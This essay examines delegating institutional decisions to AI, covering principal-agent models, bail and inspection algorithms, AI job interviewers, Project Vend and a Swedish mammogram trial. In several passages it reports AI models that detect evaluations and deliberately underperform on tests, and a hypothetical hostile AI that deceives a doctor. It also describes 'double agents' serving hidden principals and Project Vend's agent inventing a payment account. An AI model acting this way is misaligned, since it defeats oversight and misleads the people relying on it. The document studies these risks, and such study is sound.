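Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, by who holds authority and whether the principal gains from a better system.

A "replacement" AI has authority and is good enough that improving it is worthwhile even if staff stop making an effort. An "augmentation" AI advises a human whose effort barely depends on the AI's quality, so improving it helps too. The other two types are stranger because the principal deliberately keeps the AI worse than it could be.

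An "unreliable" AI has authority but performs below what is technically possible, so that staff stay alert for the cases it misses. Suppose caseworkers resolve every case the AI leaves open when it leaves 40% open, but stop looking when it leaves only 20%. With α still at 0.8, the weaker system gives the director a payoff of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the stronger one gives her 0.80. The weaker system is better for her only when effort collapses suddenly, as it does here. With the quadratic costs of the worked example, her payoff first falls and then rises as E increases, so she wants either the best system available or none.

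An "antagonistic" AI leaves the human in charge but makes suggestions he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them. If E = 0.5 and the system's suggestions are worth 0.8 to the director but nothing to the caseworker, his effort rises from 0.75 to 1 and her payoff from 0.725 to 0.80. She could get the same 0.80 by switching the system off, so this is a poor reason to buy one. An antagonistic AI is more attractive when staff do too little without any AI.

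Athey gave a hiring example in an interview with Stanford's business school (Miller 2020). Managers who prefer applicants like themselves will be content with an AI trained on their own past choices. An unbiased AI antagonises them, and they read every application closely so that they can argue for the people they favour. They work harder, but they use the extra effort to defend the bias their employer wanted to reduce. More effort helps the principal only if the human's favourite option is also reasonably good for the principal.

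A public office would also find it hard to justify deliberately weakening a system to keep staff alert. The director may get better results on average, but the tenants whose cases the weakened system gets wrong would be harmed.

Some evidence supports the drop in effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of different quality. Those with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one, who were less inclined to accept its choice automatically. The experiment had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 applicants, according to an account by Ethan Mollick quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. It supports the claim that a better AI reduces effort, but it does not test whether taking authority away reduces effort further, because the recruiters kept the final decision throughout.

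An office can also divide its cases between AI and people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared selective automation, in which the AI decides some cases and people decide the rest, with arrangements that also show people the AI's predictions. Both automation and human judgment were valuable, but showing people the predictions added almost nothing. This favours escalating some cases to a caseworker over having one review every recommendation, provided the system can identify which cases to escalate.

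### Does anyone know how reliable the system is?

That is a big proviso. In the model, an AI that fails to find the answer gives no answer, and the caseworker can take over. A real system that is right 90% of the time may be wrong the other 10% without giving any sign of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong.

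In the worked example, if the AI has authority at E = 0.9 and always gives an answer, the caseworker never decides. If a wrong answer also harms the director as much as a right one benefits her, her payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80, the same as with no AI. If wrong answers do twice as much harm, it drops to 0.70. The accuracy an office should demand therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes do and whether anyone can undo them, which is easier for a late passport than for an eviction.

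The model also assumes that everyone knows E. Suppose the director and the caseworker both believe E is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. If the AI has authority, the caseworker makes almost no effort and the director gets 0.54. If the caseworker has authority, he still makes a fair effort and the director gets 0.665. Both results are worse than having no AI, but keeping a human in charge limits the damage from overrating the system.

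Testing the system beforehand should help, but only if it behaves the same way in use. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models recognised that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed on tests. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a proposal by Chen and colleagues to mix tests with real tasks without telling the AI which is which. If there are enough tests and the AI remembers its past imperfectly, they eventually expose a badly behaved system. A model that can recognise a test would undermine this method.

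### Does the system want what the director wants?

Athey and colleagues assume in their basic model that the AI always picks the principal's favourite option, because software doesn't shirk. They relax this assumption when they discuss biased systems, and they acknowledge that it is hard to give an AI the right objective. The assumption matters a good deal. If the AI decides at E = 0.9 but its choices are slightly off target, the director does better than with no AI only if each choice is worth at least 88% as much to her as her favourite.

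*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why tying pay to results, the standard remedy for human managers, does not work on AI agents. Jensen and Meckling (1976) divided the cost of delegation into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring her, and a "residual loss" from decisions that still differ from what she would have chosen. Performance pay reduces this loss when the agent is a human manager, but it cannot correct the causes of an AI agent's loss. The AI agent works from an incomplete objective, and it may also rely on information the principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a claim on a seller's web page. Giving it more powers saves her reviewing time but increases the number of actions that can go wrong.

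An AI may also serve somebody else's interests. Stocker and Lehr discuss "double agents" that appear to work for the user while favouring "shadow principals", such as the model's supplier or an advertiser. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers all influence what an agent does, whereas the law of agency treats each relationship as one between two parties. The housing director might set the right objective and still get a system whose vendor, to avoid bad publicity, made it cautious about refusals.

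A human can sign off on a decision without fully controlling it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to systems that draw up the options. A manager who picks from three proposals has formal authority, but the system decided which three she saw and how to describe the trade-offs. In the equations, the caseworker with authority searches among all the options. If he only chooses from the AI's list, the human-authority payoff overstates the value of his authority.

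How closely the AI's goals must match the principal's depends on how much she delegates. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier models assume the principal knows the agent's bias. Their model lets her be uncertain about both its values and its accuracy. They prove that she must trust the agent almost completely if she is to let it decide whatever problem arises. Even if they share values, whenever she learns that the agent expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. Any difference in their values must be very small.

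The conditions for delegating only one kind of problem are much looser. People give their savings to an adviser whose fees they resent because the adviser invests better than they would. Likewise, an AI with imperfect goals can be worth using for one service if it is accurate enough there. Herrmann and colleagues add a complication they call reach. A more capable agent has options that a human lacks, including sophisticated manipulation, so it faces different problems. A record built on the caseworker's old cases may be a poor guide to how the agent would handle these new problems. The researchers' result supports choosing services one at a time, but not setting a target such as half of a government's operations.

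Fudenberg and Liang go further and consider an AI that may be hostile. In their example, a doctor knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. The doctor gives an AI a further fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. The payoff is 1 for each treated patient who is helped and −1 for each who is harmed. Without advice the doctor treats nobody and gets 0. An honest AI might reveal that the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, which raises the average payoff per patient to 0.4. A hostile AI could instead claim that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody else does. The doctor can't detect the lie, because it fits the known total of 40%, and so treats the whole larger group. None of them benefit, and the average payoff falls to −0.6.

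Their remedy is to limit how many people the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI can single out only 1% of all patients, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. For some intermediate levels of trust, the best design lets the AI's evidence be enough to decide that a patient should be treated, but never enough to decide that a patient should not be. The split suggested above for work permits in the UAE, where software grants renewals and people decide refusals, follows a similar rule, although the more serious error there is usually a wrong refusal.

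### Is the director's interest the institution's?

The analysis so far has measured success by the director's payoff, and the model includes no payoff for tenants or voters. That is defensible for a shop whose owner bears the losses, but a public office exists to serve people outside it.

Suppose the director's favourite option is a quick refusal that makes her budget look better but is worth only half as much to the city as the caseworker's favourite. At E = 0.9, with efforts as before, she still prefers AI authority, which gives her 0.908 instead of 0.845. The city gets 0.46 under AI authority and about 0.75 under the caseworker's. The city does worse because the AI, working perfectly, carries out the director's wishes more fully than a member of staff would.

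Economists treat a subordinate's different preferences as a problem, and often they are, as when a caseworker favours his friends. But those preferences may also lead officials to question an abusive order, as critics of delegation point out. Aghion and Tirole argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. That protection is useless once software has replaced the employee, so the theory can favour AI authority on efficiency grounds even in an office that does not limit what its leaders can do.

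### AI as an imperfect agent in government

Athey and colleagues model one human and one AI whose efforts are separate, but government involves more layers of delegation. *New development* (2026), an article in *Public Money and Management*, describes three such relationships: an official relies on an AI agent, a senior official relies on junior staff who use AI agents, and a government pays a private firm to build them. Each can produce "delegation drift", as one side knows less than the other and their goals diverge. A senior official reading a junior's recommendation may not know whether it reflects the junior's judgment or an AI system's, and so can't tell whether the junior has stopped putting in effort.

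Wuttke and colleagues identify three problems when governments delegate to AI. Officials may be unable to assess how a system reaches its decisions, take work back from it, or contest its decisions. The second problem changes the calculation above. The director should adopt an AI only if it improves on the 0.80 she gets without one. But once she has dismissed her caseworkers, she gets nothing without the AI. A system with E at 0.5 then looks worth keeping although it delivers only 0.50, and the office can become dependent on a system it should never have adopted.

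Wuttke and colleagues tested how about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom react to the use of AI in government. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions, handled either by humans alone or with help from AI. Descriptions that mentioned only the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also made people feel they were losing control. When the text added that the state might become dependent on AI, the feeling of lost control averaged 5.43, against 4.14 for the human version, and trust fell below the human level. Warnings about opacity or the difficulty of challenging decisions had similar effects. Between 66% and 71% of those who read any of the three warnings wanted less AI in government.

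Respondents were reacting to a few paragraphs about hypothetical systems, and warnings naturally worry people. The result for the favourable description is stronger evidence, because nothing in that description suggested a risk. Better service came with a weaker sense of control, so a government can't treat satisfaction with a faster service as consent to the delegation.

Legal scholars have looked for controls that don't depend on motivating the agent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses economics and the common law of agency to examine what information AI agents have that their users lack, how much discretion they have, and whose interests they serve. He finds that incentives, monitoring and other usual remedies have limits when the agent is an AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, turns to administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies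 that know more than the legislatures and courts above them and may drift from their original purpose. Its rules specify when and what a legislature may delegate, and which procedures the agency must follow. Under similar rules, the elected council would decide which housing claims the software may settle, and the director could not widen the software's powers just because her own payoff had risen.

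## Does delegation make decisions and services better?

Careful studies of bail and restaurant inspections have found that software often predicts better than the officials it advises, and that decisions usually get worse when those officials overrule it. These findings are weaker evidence for delegation than they seem, because people kept the final decision in every study and success was measured narrowly, such as by whether a defendant turned up in court.

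The economic models above represent the AI's chance of finding the right answer as a number. Many institutions can't measure that number, because making one decision often prevents them from seeing what would have happened under another. A housing office that refuses a tenant emergency money never learns whether it would have kept her in her flat. Economists have studied this problem closely in American bail courts.

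### What would the jailed defendants have done?

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. American judges make millions of these decisions a year, and each depends on predicting whether the defendant would miss his court date or commit a crime if released. Courts can check these predictions only for the defendants they release, because they cannot know what a jailed defendant would have done.

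Suppose ten defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge releases six, one of whom offends, and jails four. An analyst who assumes that the four resemble the six will conclude that if an algorithm released all ten, about one in six would offend. But perhaps the judge had read that three of the four had threatened a witness. If those three would have offended, releasing everyone would lead to four offenders in ten, and the analyst will have overrated the algorithm because the judge had already jailed the people it would have been wrong to release.

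Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way round this. They trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, so the researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all on record. The algorithm then chose more people from this group to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. If the defendants released by the strict judge behaved worse than those the algorithm left free, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail.

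In the simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. A national dataset gave similar results. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. Its results suggested that a key problem was that judges tended to treat irrelevant details as informative.

This algorithm had no authority over the decisions, all of which judges had made years earlier. The largest gains would require a court to follow the algorithm's ranking without exception. Courts that use such tools usually let judges overrule them, so the practical question is how those overrides affect the gains.

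### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) answers this question for a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, then recommends release or detention. The judge reads a report containing the score and usually decides before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes.

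Judges could overrule the algorithm for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

A judge may overrule a score because she is more lenient than its designers, which doesn't make her a worse predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, they relied on the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random. For each judge, they plotted the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or another arrest, against the share of defendants she released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge releases everyone.

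| Who decides | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, free to overrule the algorithm | 83% | 15.9% |
| The algorithm alone (estimate) | just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Nobody goes to jail (estimate) | 100% | 14.7% |

Defendants released by judges had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share at random. Automated decisions would have prevented roughly 300 offences a year without jailing more people.

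The last row of the table gives the misconduct rate among released defendants, which can be lower when no one is jailed even though jail prevents some misconduct by keeping people locked up. Per 100 defendants, the judges' system had about 13 cases of misconduct, and releasing everyone would have led to about 15. The city was jailing 17 of every 100 defendants to avoid one or two cases, some of them only missed court dates.

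These estimates depend heavily on the extended line. Without any assumption about jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst about everyone else, still puts the share at 87% or more. The lottery result is less precise, with a standard error of 14 points.

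The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, so a person with a good tool can do better than the tool alone. These judges overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants whose files looked similar. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, addiction and finances, none of which the algorithm considers. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant had committed a violent offence while on release.

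A court could not reliably pick out the good judges and let only them overrule the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the difference between judges is not just luck. Experience, politics and a law degree don't predict who does well, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Counting overrides would not help either, because good and bad judges make about the same number.

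Evidence from other professions is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overruled a job test hired worse staff. They also cite a study in which doctors and their relatives followed medication guidelines less closely than other patients, perhaps because doctors know more.

### Better predictions without better inspections

An institution can also obtain better predictions and hardly use them. In early 2016 a large American city tested three ways of choosing which restaurants its health inspectors should visit (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*). Inspectors made one ranking, a simple algorithm made another from each restaurant's average number of past violations, and a more sophisticated algorithm made a third that added data from the review site Yelp. The city combined the top choices from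 all three into one randomly ordered list and asked inspectors to work down it.

Both algorithms were much better than the inspectors at finding dirty kitchens. Restaurants the algorithms picked averaged nearly 12 points for violations, with more points for serious ones, while those that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8. The simple algorithm did about as well as the sophisticated one, although the test was too small to rule out a large difference between them.

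The inspectors made the final decision about which restaurants to visit, and they favoured their own choices. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, but fewer than 30% of those that only an algorithm had. They knew that the added restaurants came from the city's data team, but not that an algorithm had picked them, so a dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain the difference.

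Inspectors said that the list ignored travel distance, which would be a good reason to depart from it. But Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had often driven past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had recommended. Their choices were also not significantly better at catching overdue inspections or more serious violations. The published version by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) accepts that inspectors were partly pursuing other goals, but finds that they did not achieve them any better.

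Outcomes are missing here too, because inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists and nobody knows how clean the others were. If inspectors skipped the cleaner restaurants among the algorithms' picks, the gain from following the algorithms would be smaller than it looks. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured the algorithms' higher-ranked picks, which makes such skipping less likely.

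The city never tried making the list binding. A binding list might have captured most of the gain, or it might have kept sending inspectors back to the same restaurants because of flawed records. Some inspectors are stricter than others, so a restaurant can have a long record of violations because of who inspected it. An algorithm that learns from that record will rate the restaurant as dirtier than it is.

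Glaeser and colleagues interviewed inspection departments in 29 other cities and found that all of them let inspectors choose which restaurants to inspect. Seven departments used some kind of data-driven algorithm, but in one of those, 39% of inspectors had never looked at its recommendations. Most of the rest thought they lacked the data or expertise to use one, though all of them had the inspection records that the simple algorithm needs.

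### When does a person plus AI do worse?

Most of the judges and inspectors had advice from a system that predicted better than they did, but they didn't use it as well as they could have. Laboratory experiments show a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

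Combining people and AI improved on either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing among set options, as most benefit, bail and permit decisions do. Combinations did better at creating things such as text.

Arithmetic explains much of this. When a caseworker reverses an AI's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tenant qualifies for help, she improves the decision only if the AI was wrong. Her overrides therefore help on balance only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases she reverses. If the AI is wrong in 40% of all cases, she needs to be only slightly better than chance at spotting its mistakes. If it is wrong in 10%, she must pick cases where it is wrong more than five times as often as usual. The more accurate the AI is, the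 harder it is for her to improve on its decisions, even if she stays just as attentive.

The best 10% of bail judges could apparently find such cases, because they used facts the algorithm didn't have. So human sign-off is most likely to improve accuracy where staff have relevant information that the system lacks. A caseworker who is shown only the AI's answer and the payslips it was based on has little to add. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier also suggests this.

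The pooled experiments have limits as evidence about institutions. In most of them, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, so they reveal little about arrangements in which the person and the AI do different parts of the job.

### AI asks the questions and recruiters decide

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a division of that kind at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires customer service staff for large American and European companies. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, to an AI voice agent called Anna, or to a choice between the two. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview along with standardised test results and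 decided whom to hire.

According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomised 67,056 of them. The main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants whom the AI interviewed and 8.70% of those whom people interviewed, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would lead to worse results.

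Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to be there a month later. The AI interviewer therefore probably didn't raise the number of offers just by making weak candidates look better, since more of those hires should then have dropped out. The latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports that the people hired were no less productive.

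The proposed explanation is that the AI interviews more consistently. When many recruiters each interview in their own way, the interviews differ for reasons unrelated to the applicants. The AI covered more of the required topics on average while still responding to each applicant's answers, so recruiters had more comparable information to judge.

Some of the gain may come from how recruiters reviewed the interviews rather than from the AI's interviewing. Recruiters reviewed the AI's interviews and their own, but never a colleague's, and they may judge an interview differently when they did not conduct it. They also spent about twice as long reviewing the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The longer review could have improved their decisions by itself, and it uses up part of the time that the AI saved.

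The AI had no formal authority over hiring, but it gained some real authority because the follow-up questions it chose influenced what recruiters knew. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews less weight than their own and relied more on the language test, apparently to compensate.

Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, although they found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of AI interviews had technical problems.

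This is strong evidence, but it covers one task in one firm, for entry-level jobs, and the main test of a good hire was whether they stayed a month. The firm had no role in the analysis, but after the study Jabarian accepted an unpaid post there as chief AI economist. *Better Together* (2025), a separate randomised experiment with 36,862 applicants, found that AI-assisted interviews raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points. However, that pass rate reflects employers' judgments of applicants and doesn't measure how well they do the job.

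### When the AI runs the business

Project Vend gave an AI more authority than any of these studies did. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

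In a follow-up Anthropic published that December, newer models ran the shop with better tools, and weeks with a loss became rare. Part of the improvement came from an ordinary office procedure that required the agent to check a product's price and delivery time before quoting a customer. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less, and staff could still talk the shop's agent into bad deals.

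The trial changed the model, the tools and the rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no human shopkeeper for comparison. A person might have made more money, or might have given up because customers enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. The result is still useful to an institution that wants to give an AI agent authority, because rules could prevent the kinds of mistakes the agent made early on. But one profitable shop isn't enough to assume that delegation works, since another agent, Mona, over-ordered for Andon Labs' Stockholm café.

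### From better predictions to better service

Bail is an unusually favourable setting for an algorithm because the law gives judges a narrow task. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges must release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and may consider other facts only if they bear on the risk of misconduct. The outcome the algorithm predicts is therefore close to the institution's purpose. Even so, a judge might reasonably worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or care about treating racial groups equally.

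Judges still did worse than the algorithm when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. However, about a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the algorithm did. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so the others had not been giving up accuracy for fairness.

Few institutions have such a narrow purpose. Restaurant inspections are supposed to find dirty kitchens and also give owners of clean ones a reason to keep them clean. If an algorithm stops sending inspectors to restaurants with good records, inspectors could find more violations per visit even as kitchens across the city get dirtier. An eight-week trial is too short to detect that.

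An average gain can also hide a loss for one group. The legal scholar Daniel Ho found that proposals to target food inspections with big data would shift enforcement away from minority and immigrant neighbourhoods, because there is less online data about their restaurants. Owners might welcome fewer visits, but their customers would lose protection, and a citywide count of violations found would not show that loss.

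Advice that people can ignore may also widen racial gaps. Albright found that when an algorithm recommended lenient bail, the difference in leniency between Black and white defendants with the same risk score grew, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

When the recruitment firm let applicants choose their interviewer, about 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, offering this choice helps employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones, compared with having the firm assign interviewers.

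Public agencies rarely have evidence as good as the recruitment firm's. The UAE's figures cover speed and volume, so they don't show whether refusals were correct. Speed can also do harm, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Appeal records, like bail records, are an incomplete guide to errors, because they reveal mistakes only in the cases that people contest. They omit the tenant who doesn't understand her refusal or can't take a morning off work. A fall in appeals after an agency introduces AI could mean that decisions have improved or that the letters have become harder to challenge.

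An agency could find out with methods these studies have already used. While introducing the system, it could randomly assign claims to the AI or to caseworkers. Experienced staff could then recheck a sample from each set, including refusals that nobody appealed, without knowing who had decided each claim. They could report error rates separately for groups such as migrants or people with irregular work. Because the two sets of claims would be alike on average, the agency wouldn't need to guess how the other method would have decided them.

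## Does it free people for the decisions that need judgment?

Supporters of delegation also expect it to give officials more time for cases that need judgment. There is good evidence that AI can take over routine work safely. In a large Swedish trial, it cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%, and radiologists still found more cancers. But hardly anyone has measured what people do with the time they save.

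### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines judgment more narrowly than the word's common use for whatever machines can't do. In its model, somebody has to choose an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ, and the payoff is u(x, θ). Prediction means using known information to generate new information, here about θ. Judgment means working out u, meaning how good or bad each action would be in each state.

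One of their examples is a bank that checks card payments. Suppose its software predicts a 3% chance that a payment is fraudulent. The bank can't act on that number until someone decides how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. If the first mistake costs £10 and the second £190, the bank should refuse any payment with a fraud risk above 5%, so it should approve this one.

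Prediction and judgment can make each other more valuable. Suppose the housing office could help a tenant move to a cheaper flat. Her lost working hours have an even chance of coming back. The move is worth 10 to her if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't, and both are equally likely whether or not her hours come back. The standard award is worth 6 in any case. The caseworker needs prediction to know whether her hours will come back, and judgment to know whether the move would suit her in each situation.

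| What the caseworker has | Average payoff, before the cost of his time |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 |
| Prediction only | 6 |
| Judgment only | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

Prediction is useless here without judgment. A caseworker who knows that the claimant's hours will come back, but not whether the move would suit her, still expects the move to be worth 5 and chooses the standard award. Once the caseworker has worked out when the move would suit her, prediction adds a point. Agrawal and colleagues show that prediction and judgment are complements in this sense as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Cheaper prediction should then make a caseworker's judgment more valuable, which is the best theoretical argument for the supporters' claim.

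But the bank has to make its judgment only once. After someone has settled on £10 and £190, software can apply the 5% rule to millions of payments without anyone considering each one. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that in complex settings, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible. Housing claims are harder to automate than card payments because nobody can list in advance everything that might count as "exceptional hardship". An office that tried would move the judgment from its caseworkers to whoever wrote the list, much as happened with student grants in the Netherlands.

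Agrawal and colleagues also assumed that only people could exercise judgment, since no AI at the time could work out what people value. Current language models can at least make a plausible guess at what a tenant would want. But how much a city should spend to prevent one eviction depends on whose values count, and guessing those values well doesn't give software the right to decide for the city.

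### Who handles the exceptions?

Organisations separated routine work from difficult decisions long before AI. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes him to illustrate a model of organisations that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. In this model, less knowledgeable "workers" attempt every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers".

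Suppose workers can solve a share z of problems themselves, and each request for help takes an expert a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem. One expert can then support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. If h is 0.5, one expert can support 10 workers who solve 80% of problems themselves, or 20 who solve 90%. A small increase in the share of problems workers can solve therefore lets each expert support many more of them.

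Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model and compare two kinds. Autonomous AI can do a job by itself or advise someone. Assist-only AI can advise a person but can't do the job, either because the technology is too weak or because a regulator forbids it.

If an autonomous AI is about as good as a routine worker, it pushes people out of routine work and into problem-solving, as supporters of delegation expect. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can now supervise cheap AI workers. If the AI is weak enough, the least knowledgeable lose because it competes with them for routine jobs. They also get worse help, because the best problem-solvers now assist the AI and leave them to people who until recently did routine work themselves.

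The result reverses if the AI is as good as a solver, because it then pushes the weaker solvers into routine work. In this case, the least knowledgeable people gain because they get cheap expert help, and the most knowledgeable still gain. People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose. So in this model, AI frees people for harder decisions only while it is worse at those decisions than they are.

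Assist-only AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it solves problems they would otherwise have to take to someone else and can't replace them. The most knowledgeable do less well than with autonomous AI, because assist-only AI competes with them as an adviser but can't do their routine work. Total output is also lower. A law that forbids AI to decide cases alone may therefore spread the gains more evenly but make them smaller.

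These results assume that there is always more work than people and AI together can do, so nobody becomes unemployed. But a housing office has a limited number of claims. Ide and Talamàs also model the case where there is more computing power than the available work requires. In that case, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people work only on the problems the AI can't solve.

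### A thousand housing claims

Suppose the housing office receives 1,000 claims a month. Nine hundred are routine and take a caseworker 15 minutes each, and 100 are hard and take an hour each. The routine claims take 225 hours in total and the hard ones take 100. If an AI system settles the routine claims and passes the hard ones to caseworkers, it frees 225 of the staff's 325 hours, or 69%.

If the system fails to recognise a fifth of the hard claims, it decides 20 of them without anyone looking. This would look like an improvement in the office's records, because staff would spend 80 hours on escalated claims instead of 100, and the total saving would rise to 245 hours. A manager who judged the system by time saved would prefer a version that missed even more hard claims.

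A fifth may be pessimistic, but systems that work alone do miss cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. The AI detected 87.2% of those with the disease, enough to meet the trial's targets, and missed about one in eight.

The office could make its system more cautious. Suppose the system then escalated another 90 routine claims, along with 15 of the 20 hard ones it had missed. Staff would spend 22.5 hours on the extra routine claims, or an hour and a half for each extra hard claim caught. That seems worthwhile when the alternative may be a wrongful refusal that causes someone to lose her home.

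More caution would help only if the system's predictions were uncertain for the claims it was missing. Suppose a tenant's payslips are in order, but she cut her hours to nurse her dying mother. A system that escalates claims when its predictions are uncertain would not escalate hers, because it can calculate her income with near certainty. Her claim is hard because someone must decide how much her reason for working less should count, which is what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, as distinct from prediction.

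The cases passed to people can also need little judgment, as with the Dutch child benefit applications that went to civil servants because data was missing. A caseworker who spends an hour tracking down a foreign birth certificate is handling an exception but using very little judgment.

The office could also recheck a random tenth of the 920 claims that the system settled. This would take about 24 hours and find around two of the 20 missed claims. Over a year, the rechecks would give a fair estimate of how many hard claims the system misses, but most of the affected tenants would never hear from a caseworker.

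The office still has to decide how to use the 225 hours. It could give each hard claim three and a quarter hours instead of one, or it could dismiss about seven in ten of its caseworkers and keep each hard claim at one hour. The AI performs equally well under both plans. Supporters of delegation describe the first plan, but the finance department may have approved the purchase because of the second. Even without dismissals, an office that stops replacing people who leave will gradually end up with as few caseworkers as under the second plan.

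The saving also shrinks if a caseworker must sign off on every routine claim. At five minutes each, sign-off takes 75 hours and leaves a saving of 150 hours. At 15 minutes each, it takes as long as deciding the claims did before. Delegation with sign-off on every claim therefore saves much time only if staff check claims much faster than they used to decide them, and it is unclear whether they would still catch errors at that speed.

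### The Swedish mammogram trial

The strongest test of the supporters' claim comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard or a version in which AI rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans, but radiologists were told to look at these marks only at the end of their own reading.

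Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported what the screening found:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Meetings to discuss difficult scans | 2,023 | 1,958 |

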